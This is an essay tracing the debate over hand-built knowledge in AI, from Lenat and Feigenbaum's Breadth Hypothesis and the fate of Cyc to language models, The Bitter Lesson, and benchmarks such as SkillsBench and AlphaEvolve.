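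Lenat and Feigenbaum anticipated the complaint that they were returning to the general methods they had rejected. They answered that most of a system's power still comes from specific knowledge of its task, which works well in situations like those in which people acquired it. The system falls back on broader knowledge when the situation is new. That broader knowledge is still knowledge, since an analogy with a car engine, for example, draws on specific facts about engines. The Knowledge Principle and the Breadth Hypothesis are consistent as long as most cases are familiar. For a task in which nearly every case is new, the Breadth Hypothesis would matter more.

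These examples show that some knowledge was missing, but not that a huge general knowledge base is the best remedy. One extra rule, that the patient must be human, would prevent the measles diagnosis, so the argument depends on there being too many such omissions for anyone to foresee.

Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, tried a less laborious remedy. They point out that a system can also fail inside its own specialty, on combinations of data that its experts never considered, where common sense would not help. For each path through its rules, their program recorded the values in the cases that had followed that path, and it gave a warning when a new case had a value outside that record. They ran it on 21,822 thyroid cases, starting with no rules, while a second program acted as the expert and corrected the errors that came with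 a warning. The system was wrong on 2.8 percent of cases, but it was wrong without giving a warning on only 0.4 percent. It also gave unnecessary warnings on about 15 percent of cases.

The method worked less well where only the combination of values was unusual. In tic-tac-toe, where the meaning of one square depends on the others, it missed 28 percent of the errors. After a warning, a person also still has to handle the case. That may be acceptable in a laboratory with a specialist available, but Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted a program that could then work out for itself what the hole in the base plate meant.

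### Adding knowledge or rebuilding the program

McCarthy commented on a draft of the paper in June 1987, mainly questioning whether a program can become broad just by acquiring more knowledge. MYCIN had no representation of events in time, so it could not plan, and it did not know that bacteria are organisms. He asked whether someone could fill these gaps by adding rules or would have to rewrite the program with a new ontology, meaning a new set of the kinds of things it can represent. If MYCIN needed rewriting, newer systems might too, perhaps every five years. He guessed that MYCIN needed a new foundation but that its existing rules could carry over more or less intact.

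In his earlier essay, McCarthy explained that MYCIN's rules led directly from facts about the patient to a recommended treatment. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of treatment, but the program could not predict those effects, so it could not say what would happen if, for example, the patient took penicillin. The cholera case would require it to represent two processes at once, with the antibiotic killing the bacteria while the patient lost fluid. McCarthy considered finding a convenient way to express common-sense knowledge about simultaneous events a major unsolved problem. If he was right, thousands more rules of the kind MYCIN already had would not have enabled it to represent such events.

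The published paper partly answers this by describing Cyc, the large common-sense knowledge base that Lenat's team was building. The team added new kinds of entry whenever something proved awkward to represent, and was putting much of its effort into time, space and belief. This policy is for a system designed to grow, and it leaves open whether an existing expert system could use the additions without being rewritten.

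McCarthy's other objection was about combining knowledge. Suppose a program has knowledge about horses and about children's birthday parties, but nothing connecting them, and someone proposes bringing a horse to a party to give rides. The program must determine whether the horse suits the children's ages, what to do about frightened children, and whether the others should watch or play while each child rides. Neither body of knowledge contains the answers. McCarthy thought solving such problems clearly required logic or something equivalent.

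Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a large knowledge base needed only local consistency, which they called coherence. Physicists worked for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light, and a program could likewise keep working after deriving a contradiction by backing up a little and trying another line of reasoning. They also wanted to store control strategies as knowledge, in line with their "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis.

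Local consistency allows the facts about horses and parties to coexist even if they conflict somewhere, but the program has to use both together for the rides. Stored strategies could help only if one of them specified how to find and combine the relevant facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum explicitly postponed the problem of finding those facts. They proposed to wait until their programs were discovering distant analogies through long searches, then study what people know that makes such searches unnecessary and add that knowledge to the system.

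### Programs that surprise their builders

This postponement followed from their view of research, the Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis. They believed that intelligence was so poorly understood that the most productive way to study it was to build hypotheses into programs, run them and revise the hypotheses when the results were surprising. A program must therefore be capable of behaviour its builder does not expect, or running it cannot prove the builder wrong. Lenat's early program PUP5 failed this requirement. It was bound to produce the one program it was built to produce, so its success revealed nothing about intelligence. They also recommended working on difficult problems, because simple ones can be solved in too many ways.

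Lenat designed AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics, as a reaction against PUP5. His *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how AM began with about a hundred sketchy concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics. It kept a prioritised list of small tasks with reasons for each, such as looking for generalisations of prime numbers because primes had proved useful. Within an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as the unique factorisation of every whole number above 1 into primes.

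AM ran out of productive ideas. Its successor, Eurisko, which was also designed to discover new heuristics, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields and reached limits too. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected computing time to be the obstacle, but they concluded that the programs had started with too little knowledge, since what a system can learn depends on the knowledge it already has. They also concluded that a program needs "a massive fraction of consensus reality" from the beginning. Their main experiments became evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis.

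Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, objected that this was the third explanation of the same results. Lenat's dissertation had attributed them to AM's inability to create new heuristics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, then emphasised how the programs represented concepts. According to Dietterich, AM's mathematical concepts corresponded closely to short pieces of code in Lisp, the programming language it used, so small changes to the code often produced another interesting concept. Nobody had tested any of the three explanations rigorously.

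Dietterich suspected that AM's operations for creating concepts produced a high proportion of interesting ones, in which case neither the heuristics nor everyday knowledge mattered much. As evidence, he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose program applied operations by brute force and found arithmetic operations from addition to logarithms. That result weakens AM's successes as evidence for heuristics, but it does not explain why Eurisko stalled in other fields.

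Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, gives Lenat more credit for following up AM at all, when most AI projects were abandoned after a few striking examples. Still, a surprise shows only that the builder's expectation was wrong. Testing whether a lack of common sense stopped AM would have required adding a large amount of it to see whether the program got further, or removing the heuristics to see whether it got less far.

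### Excluded tasks and degrees of confidence

Lenat and Feigenbaum listed tasks for which the Knowledge Principle and the Breadth Hypothesis would be inapplicable or even harmful. These included perception and movement, some tasks with very short deadlines, tasks that already had an adequate algorithm, and tasks that nobody could yet do well. They also listed tasks that required a great deal of common sense or involved things researchers did not know how to represent well, such as time, space and belief. They regarded most of these limits as engineering problems. A system could reason about people seeing and moving without doing either itself, and a large enough knowledge base would eventually supply the common sense. In the meantime, the exclusions restricted their claims mainly to tasks whose experts could put much of their knowledge into words.

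They also ranked their claims by confidence. They saw "overwhelming evidence" for the Knowledge Principle and the Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis, and strong evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis, though they said elsewhere that it lacked the hard evidence to be called a principle. They had only a moderate basis for their plan to build the knowledge base by hand and then have the system learn by reading and discovery, and only suggestive evidence that anyone could carry it out before 2000. The high rank of the Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis is the hardest to justify, because it is advice about how to do research and their main support for it was their own experience with AM and Eurisko. That experience had surprised them, but it did not show why the programs stopped.

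## Entering knowledge by hand and learning it from data

### The three-stage plan

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought AM and Eurisko had stalled because the programs had too little knowledge, and based their plan for AI research on that diagnosis. People would first write a large, broad knowledge base by hand. Once it was big enough, the system would learn faster by reading than from people typing in knowledge. After it had learned what humanity already knew, it would have to discover the rest through its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed about a decade for each of the first two stages.

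Lenat and Feigenbaum put hand entry first because they believed that a system that knows little learns slowly. It can't tell which generalisations are worth keeping, and it has little to connect a new fact to. They compared AM and Eurisko to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees to spread.

Learning by reading seemed to have the same problem. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave the example of police who arrest demonstrators because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated violence". A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are in each case, so a program would need common sense before it could acquire any by reading. Lenat added that statistics about which words occur together do not settle such questions.

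Infants are an obvious counterexample, since they start without any facts about police. Lenat and Feigenbaum answered that evolution has prepared the brain to learn, and that nobody knew how infants learn. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) accepted that researchers could in principle reproduce whatever is built into a newborn and then raise the system for years in the real world, but he chose to write the knowledge down instead.

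The 1987 paper dismissed other shortcuts. It grouped researchers who wished that a learning program "could start from scratch" with those who thought "If only our neural net were big enough". It also argued that more parallel hardware would not help much with difficult tasks. Its example was that a million people could not cure cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months and its results determine the next one. This is a good argument about research that has to wait for experiments, but it is irrelevant to whether a large network could learn from text that people have already written.

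### The estimate of a million

Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that a knowledge base of under a million frames would significantly improve performance. A frame is a record of one concept, with slots for its properties. They expected building the knowledge base to take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade.

They cited three estimates of how much a person knows. The Cyc team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000 frames. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words, with one frame per word in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, assumed that people store four long-term memories an hour for the 200,000 hours until adulthood, or 800,000 in total.

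The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimates count different things and two of them depend on a multiplier that nobody had measured. Assuming ten memories an hour, for example, would have given two million. Lenat and Feigenbaum also set aside much larger figures based on the number of neurons and synapses, because it was unclear how the brain uses them to store memories. They proposed to settle the matter by building the knowledge base.

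The target soon grew. In 1989 Lenat wrote that the knowledge base would need tens of millions of facts, heuristics and other items. Cyc then had about half a million entries, and he expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. He expected learning to become more efficient than hand entry at about that point, and jokingly gave the date as "September 1, 1994", ten years after the project began. An entry may be smaller than a frame, so this target is not directly comparable with the earlier one, which was counted in frames.

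### What became of Cyc

Cyc's developers took ordinary sentences and asked what the writer had assumed the reader would know. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) give the example of a horse that was led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but they would take it to mean the barn if the sentence said "roof" instead of "head". A developer would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, generalise the first fact to all animals, and add that anything with a head normally has only one.

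A general rule could replace many facts that would otherwise be typed in by hand. The team gave Cyc the biological classification of living things and the rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. For 10,000 kinds of organism, the classification and the rule together replaced roughly a hundred million separate statements, such as "no moose is a mouse".

In late 1995, Lenat reported about a million hand-written assertions after a person-century of work, though he considered the exact number unimportant. The expected switch from entering knowledge by hand to learning it had not happened, and he now had high hopes for the following ten years. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus still described people writing each assertion in a logical language and checking it by hand, though software had made the work faster.

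The table compares the forecast with the outcome, using the totals from Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project.

| | Forecast in 1987 | Outcome after about 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 1 million frames | 30 million rules |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | About $50 million | $200 million |
| Start of learning mainly by reading | After about 10 years | Not reached |

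Lenat and Feigenbaum had wondered whether hand entry would slow down as the knowledge base grew, because related concepts would be harder to find, or speed up, because there would be more entries to copy and edit. Judging by the totals, it sped up somewhat, from about 10,000 assertions per person-year before 1995 to about 15,000 afterwards, though the comparison is rough because the labour includes programming. Slow entry does not seem to be why the plan failed, since the team wrote far more than the original target and reading still did not replace hand entry.

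Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that one project helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask in English for patients with bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why each patient matched. Stanford Magazine's obituary of Lenat, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, also lists the CIA and Goldman Sachs among Cyc's users. It quotes Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, as saying that techniques rooted in Cyc have touched most people's lives.

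Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is no evidence of general intelligence in it, a problem made worse by the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that built it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) likewise suggests that Cyc may have had little influence on AI research because it was a closed system. The secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude about the Breadth Hypothesis. A proper test would compare the same program's performance with and without the common-sense knowledge on tasks chosen by outsiders, but Cycorp published no such comparison.

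Cyc's general theorem prover was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out. The team switched it off and used over 1,100 specialised reasoners instead, including one for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the team often asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning and built their answer into a new module.

A historian raised this at a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Feigenbaum took the failure of general problem-solvers as an empirical fact. He said that intelligence is "knowledge almost all the way down", until one reaches a few basic rules of inference. That description fits Cyc only if its 1,100 reasoners count as knowledge. If they count as methods, Cyc needed a great deal of work on methods as well as knowledge.

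### Rules that a program learned

Feigenbaum's group showed in the 1970s that a program could find expert rules without an expert to dictate them. Meta-DENDRAL looked for general rules about which bonds break, using molecules of known structure and their mass spectra. It first listed the ways each molecule could break and matched them with the peaks in its spectrum. It then searched for rules, starting with a very general description of a breaking bond and adding details about neighbouring atoms whenever they improved the fit. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and corrected or removed those that predicted fragments missing from the data.

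In the 1977 lecture, Feigenbaum reported that the resulting rules rivalled those of the group's chemists and sometimes reproduced them. The program also found new rules for a family of ringed molecules that chemists had not fully worked out, and the group published these rules in a chemistry journal.

Meta-DENDRAL's designers gave it a vocabulary for atoms and bonds and a rough theory of which bonds could break. The program therefore supports the view that learning needs prior knowledge. However, it learned with only a modest amount of chemistry and none of the everyday knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum later thought a learning program needed.

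Few fields had such tidy data. At the 2018 meeting, Feigenbaum said that his group had wanted "a gold bar" from a doctor, containing both expertise and good judgement. Machine learning, he said, uses "gold dust" and needs perhaps 100,000 grains of it. PUFF's builders had only a couple of hundred cases. Peter Friedland, another pioneer at the meeting, pointed out that these were enough only because the specialist had explained each diagnosis.

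Feigenbaum acknowledged that large collections of data had solved machine translation after AI's computational linguists had failed. When the moderator asked whether similar methods could have produced the expert systems' rules, he said he did not know, because nobody had really worked out why multilayered neural networks succeed.

### How language models acquire knowledge

Language models get around the shortage of labelled examples because the next word in any text can serve as the label. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training then computes an error, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or piece that actually follows. If the text reads "Napoleon died on St Helena" and the network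 gave "Helena" a probability of 0.01, the error is 4.6. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.7.

The training procedure calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words. The parameters come to encode the fact that Napoleon died on St Helena, without anyone entering it, because encoding it improves the predictions. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

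The success of large language models supports the claim that broad competence takes a great deal of knowledge, since they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It also supports the idea that knowledge speeds up learning. A trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which an untrained network cannot do.

But training begins with random parameters, so the models are a counterexample to the claim that people must write the first large body of knowledge by hand. They also routinely resolve sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators, a task Lenat thought was beyond statistical methods. And their knowledge is not explicit, because it is spread across the parameters, with no separate rules for an engineer to read or change.

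People still supply most of this knowledge, because they wrote the text, but they didn't write it for a machine, so no expert has to spend time entering it. Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed only that hand entry was the fastest method "in the 80's", and they were probably right. They were wrong to expect that a hand-built knowledge base would have to come before learning from text. Reid Smith, who worked on Schlumberger's expert systems, told the 2018 meeting that computing power had grown by four orders of magnitude since the 1980s, not counting specialised chips, and that the internet now held thousands of examples of almost everything.

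### The Bitter Lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then levels off. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could make use of unlimited computing power.

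In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum treated faster machines as a constant-factor speedup, which a problem's exponential growth soon overwhelms. Sutton disagreed, pointing out that the cost of computing also falls exponentially, so a researcher who plans around today's machines will be overtaken. For pure search, this only partly answers the 1987 argument, because even a large increase in speed lets a program look only a few decisions further ahead. Sutton's case is stronger for learning, where a program can use computing power to acquire knowledge that shortens later searches.

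Sutton objected to people building knowledge into programs by hand, so his essay conflicts with knowledge engineering more than with the Knowledge Principle. A program that learns to play Go from its own games still ends up with a great deal of specific knowledge about Go.

Language models don't clearly support either side. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that they use massive computation, as his essay recommends, but also depend on human knowledge in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

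### Testing strategies and written expertise

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares hand-made strategies with further training. The o1-ioi model had extra training for programming contests and used a hand-designed selection strategy. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, the system divided each problem into its scored parts and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The later o3 model had more reinforcement learning and did not use this strategy.

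| System | CodeForces rating | Olympiad score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi without the strategy | 1807 | 156 (random selection) |
| o1-ioi with the strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 without the strategy | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. The hand-made strategy helped, but the newer model gained more without it. During training, o3 developed its own method of checking a fast program, which was to write a slow, simple one and compare their answers. This fits Sutton's account well, but it was not a controlled test, since o3 differed from o1-ioi in several ways. OpenAI also still used a simple rule to choose o3's submissions, taking the 50 attempts that had used the most computation.

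A designed strategy did well again later in 2025, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025). The system generated many solutions with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, then clustered and ranked them much as OpenAI had done. It reached gold-medal level on that year's olympiad, a first for an open-weight model, so human design can evidently still make up for a weaker model.

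*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written expertise improves a model's work, which is closer to Feigenbaum's idea than those strategies for choosing among answers. The expertise came in "skills", which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. The researchers ran 18 combinations of a model and the software that operates it, with and without the skills, usually three times per task. Automatic tests decided whether each attempt passed, and reviewers rejected skills that gave away the answer to a particular task.

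The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and all 18 combinations improved. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in the training text. In one cybersecurity task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5 percent.

Scores rose by about 20 points on tasks whose skills were compact or of standard length, but by only 0.7 points on tasks with the most comprehensive documentation. The two groups contained different tasks, so length may not be the only cause. Skills also made results worse on 13 tasks, typically because they prescribed one elaborate procedure without specifying when to use something simpler. Bobrow and colleagues had warned in 1986 that an engineer has to work out where knowledge stops applying.

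The team also had three of the combinations write their own skills before attempting the tasks. Their pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some of the generated instructions were wrong but stated with confidence. In other cases, the model never found the instructions, or wrote them instead of working on the task. The result therefore does not show that models lack the knowledge to write good instructions. The main comparison also lacked a control with irrelevant text of the same length. Newer models have since replaced those in the test and may need less help.

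### One system in many fields

The 1971 argument for specialised knowledge started from the observation that human expertise transfers little between fields. General models now do expert work in many fields. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses general-purpose language models to write and improve programs. People provide an initial program and the code that scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve builds on the versions that score well. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied recursively, needs 49. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres.

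Such results count against the practical conclusion that high performance requires a separate program for each specialty, although people still had to write separate scoring code for each problem. They are weaker evidence against the premise about transfer. A model trained on text from chemistry, law and computer science may be good at each because it learned each, much like the collection of specialists that Feigenbaum and colleagues described in 1971. To measure transfer, researchers would have to leave one field out of the training data and test the model on it.

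The multiplication method also counts against a distinction that Feigenbaum drew in 2018. He thought that learning from data suited recognition, such as identifying a skin disease from a photograph, while constructing a scientific theory or a novel was a purely symbolic task that needed "deep thinking". A new algorithm also has to be constructed, and models that had learned from data proposed the changes that led to this one, while a scoring program selected among them.

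### Explanations and the new knowledge engineering

When AI systems stopped using explicit rules, experts lost a line of reasoning they could inspect. Lenat and Marcus illustrate the old approach with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To conclude that the person is smiling, a system like Cyc would use the rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when someone they love accomplishes something. Cyc records every step of its reasoning and the source of every rule, so an expert who disagrees can find the faulty step and correct it.

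An answer with such a record can still be wrong. Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long, and most of its rules have exceptions. If each step were right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would be right only 37 percent of the time.

A language model can also write out reasons, but these are generated text too and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lenat and Marcus describe a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected claim. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent article in a real journal and attributed it to people who had published there. Even when an expert finds an error, the model has no single rule to correct.

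Skills restore some of what was lost in the move to learning from data, because they are explicit and a specialist can read and edit them. Li and colleagues counted about two million in public and commercial collections, including duplicates across sources. Writing a good skill is recognisably knowledge engineering, with ordinary language in place of formal rules and the model in place of the inference engine. However, a model may read a skill and still not follow it, whereas MYCIN's engine always applied a rule whose conditions it had established.

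Others want to keep a formal system alongside the model. Lenat and Marcus proposed that each check the other, so that a model's claim would be suspect if no logical argument supported it, and a logical conclusion would be suspect if nothing like it appeared in human writing. Feigenbaum also favoured hybrids in 2018, citing Mobileye, which makes cameras for self-driving cars. Its chief executive had said that safe driving required a rule-based system as well as cameras, and at one point employed 600 people to write the rules.
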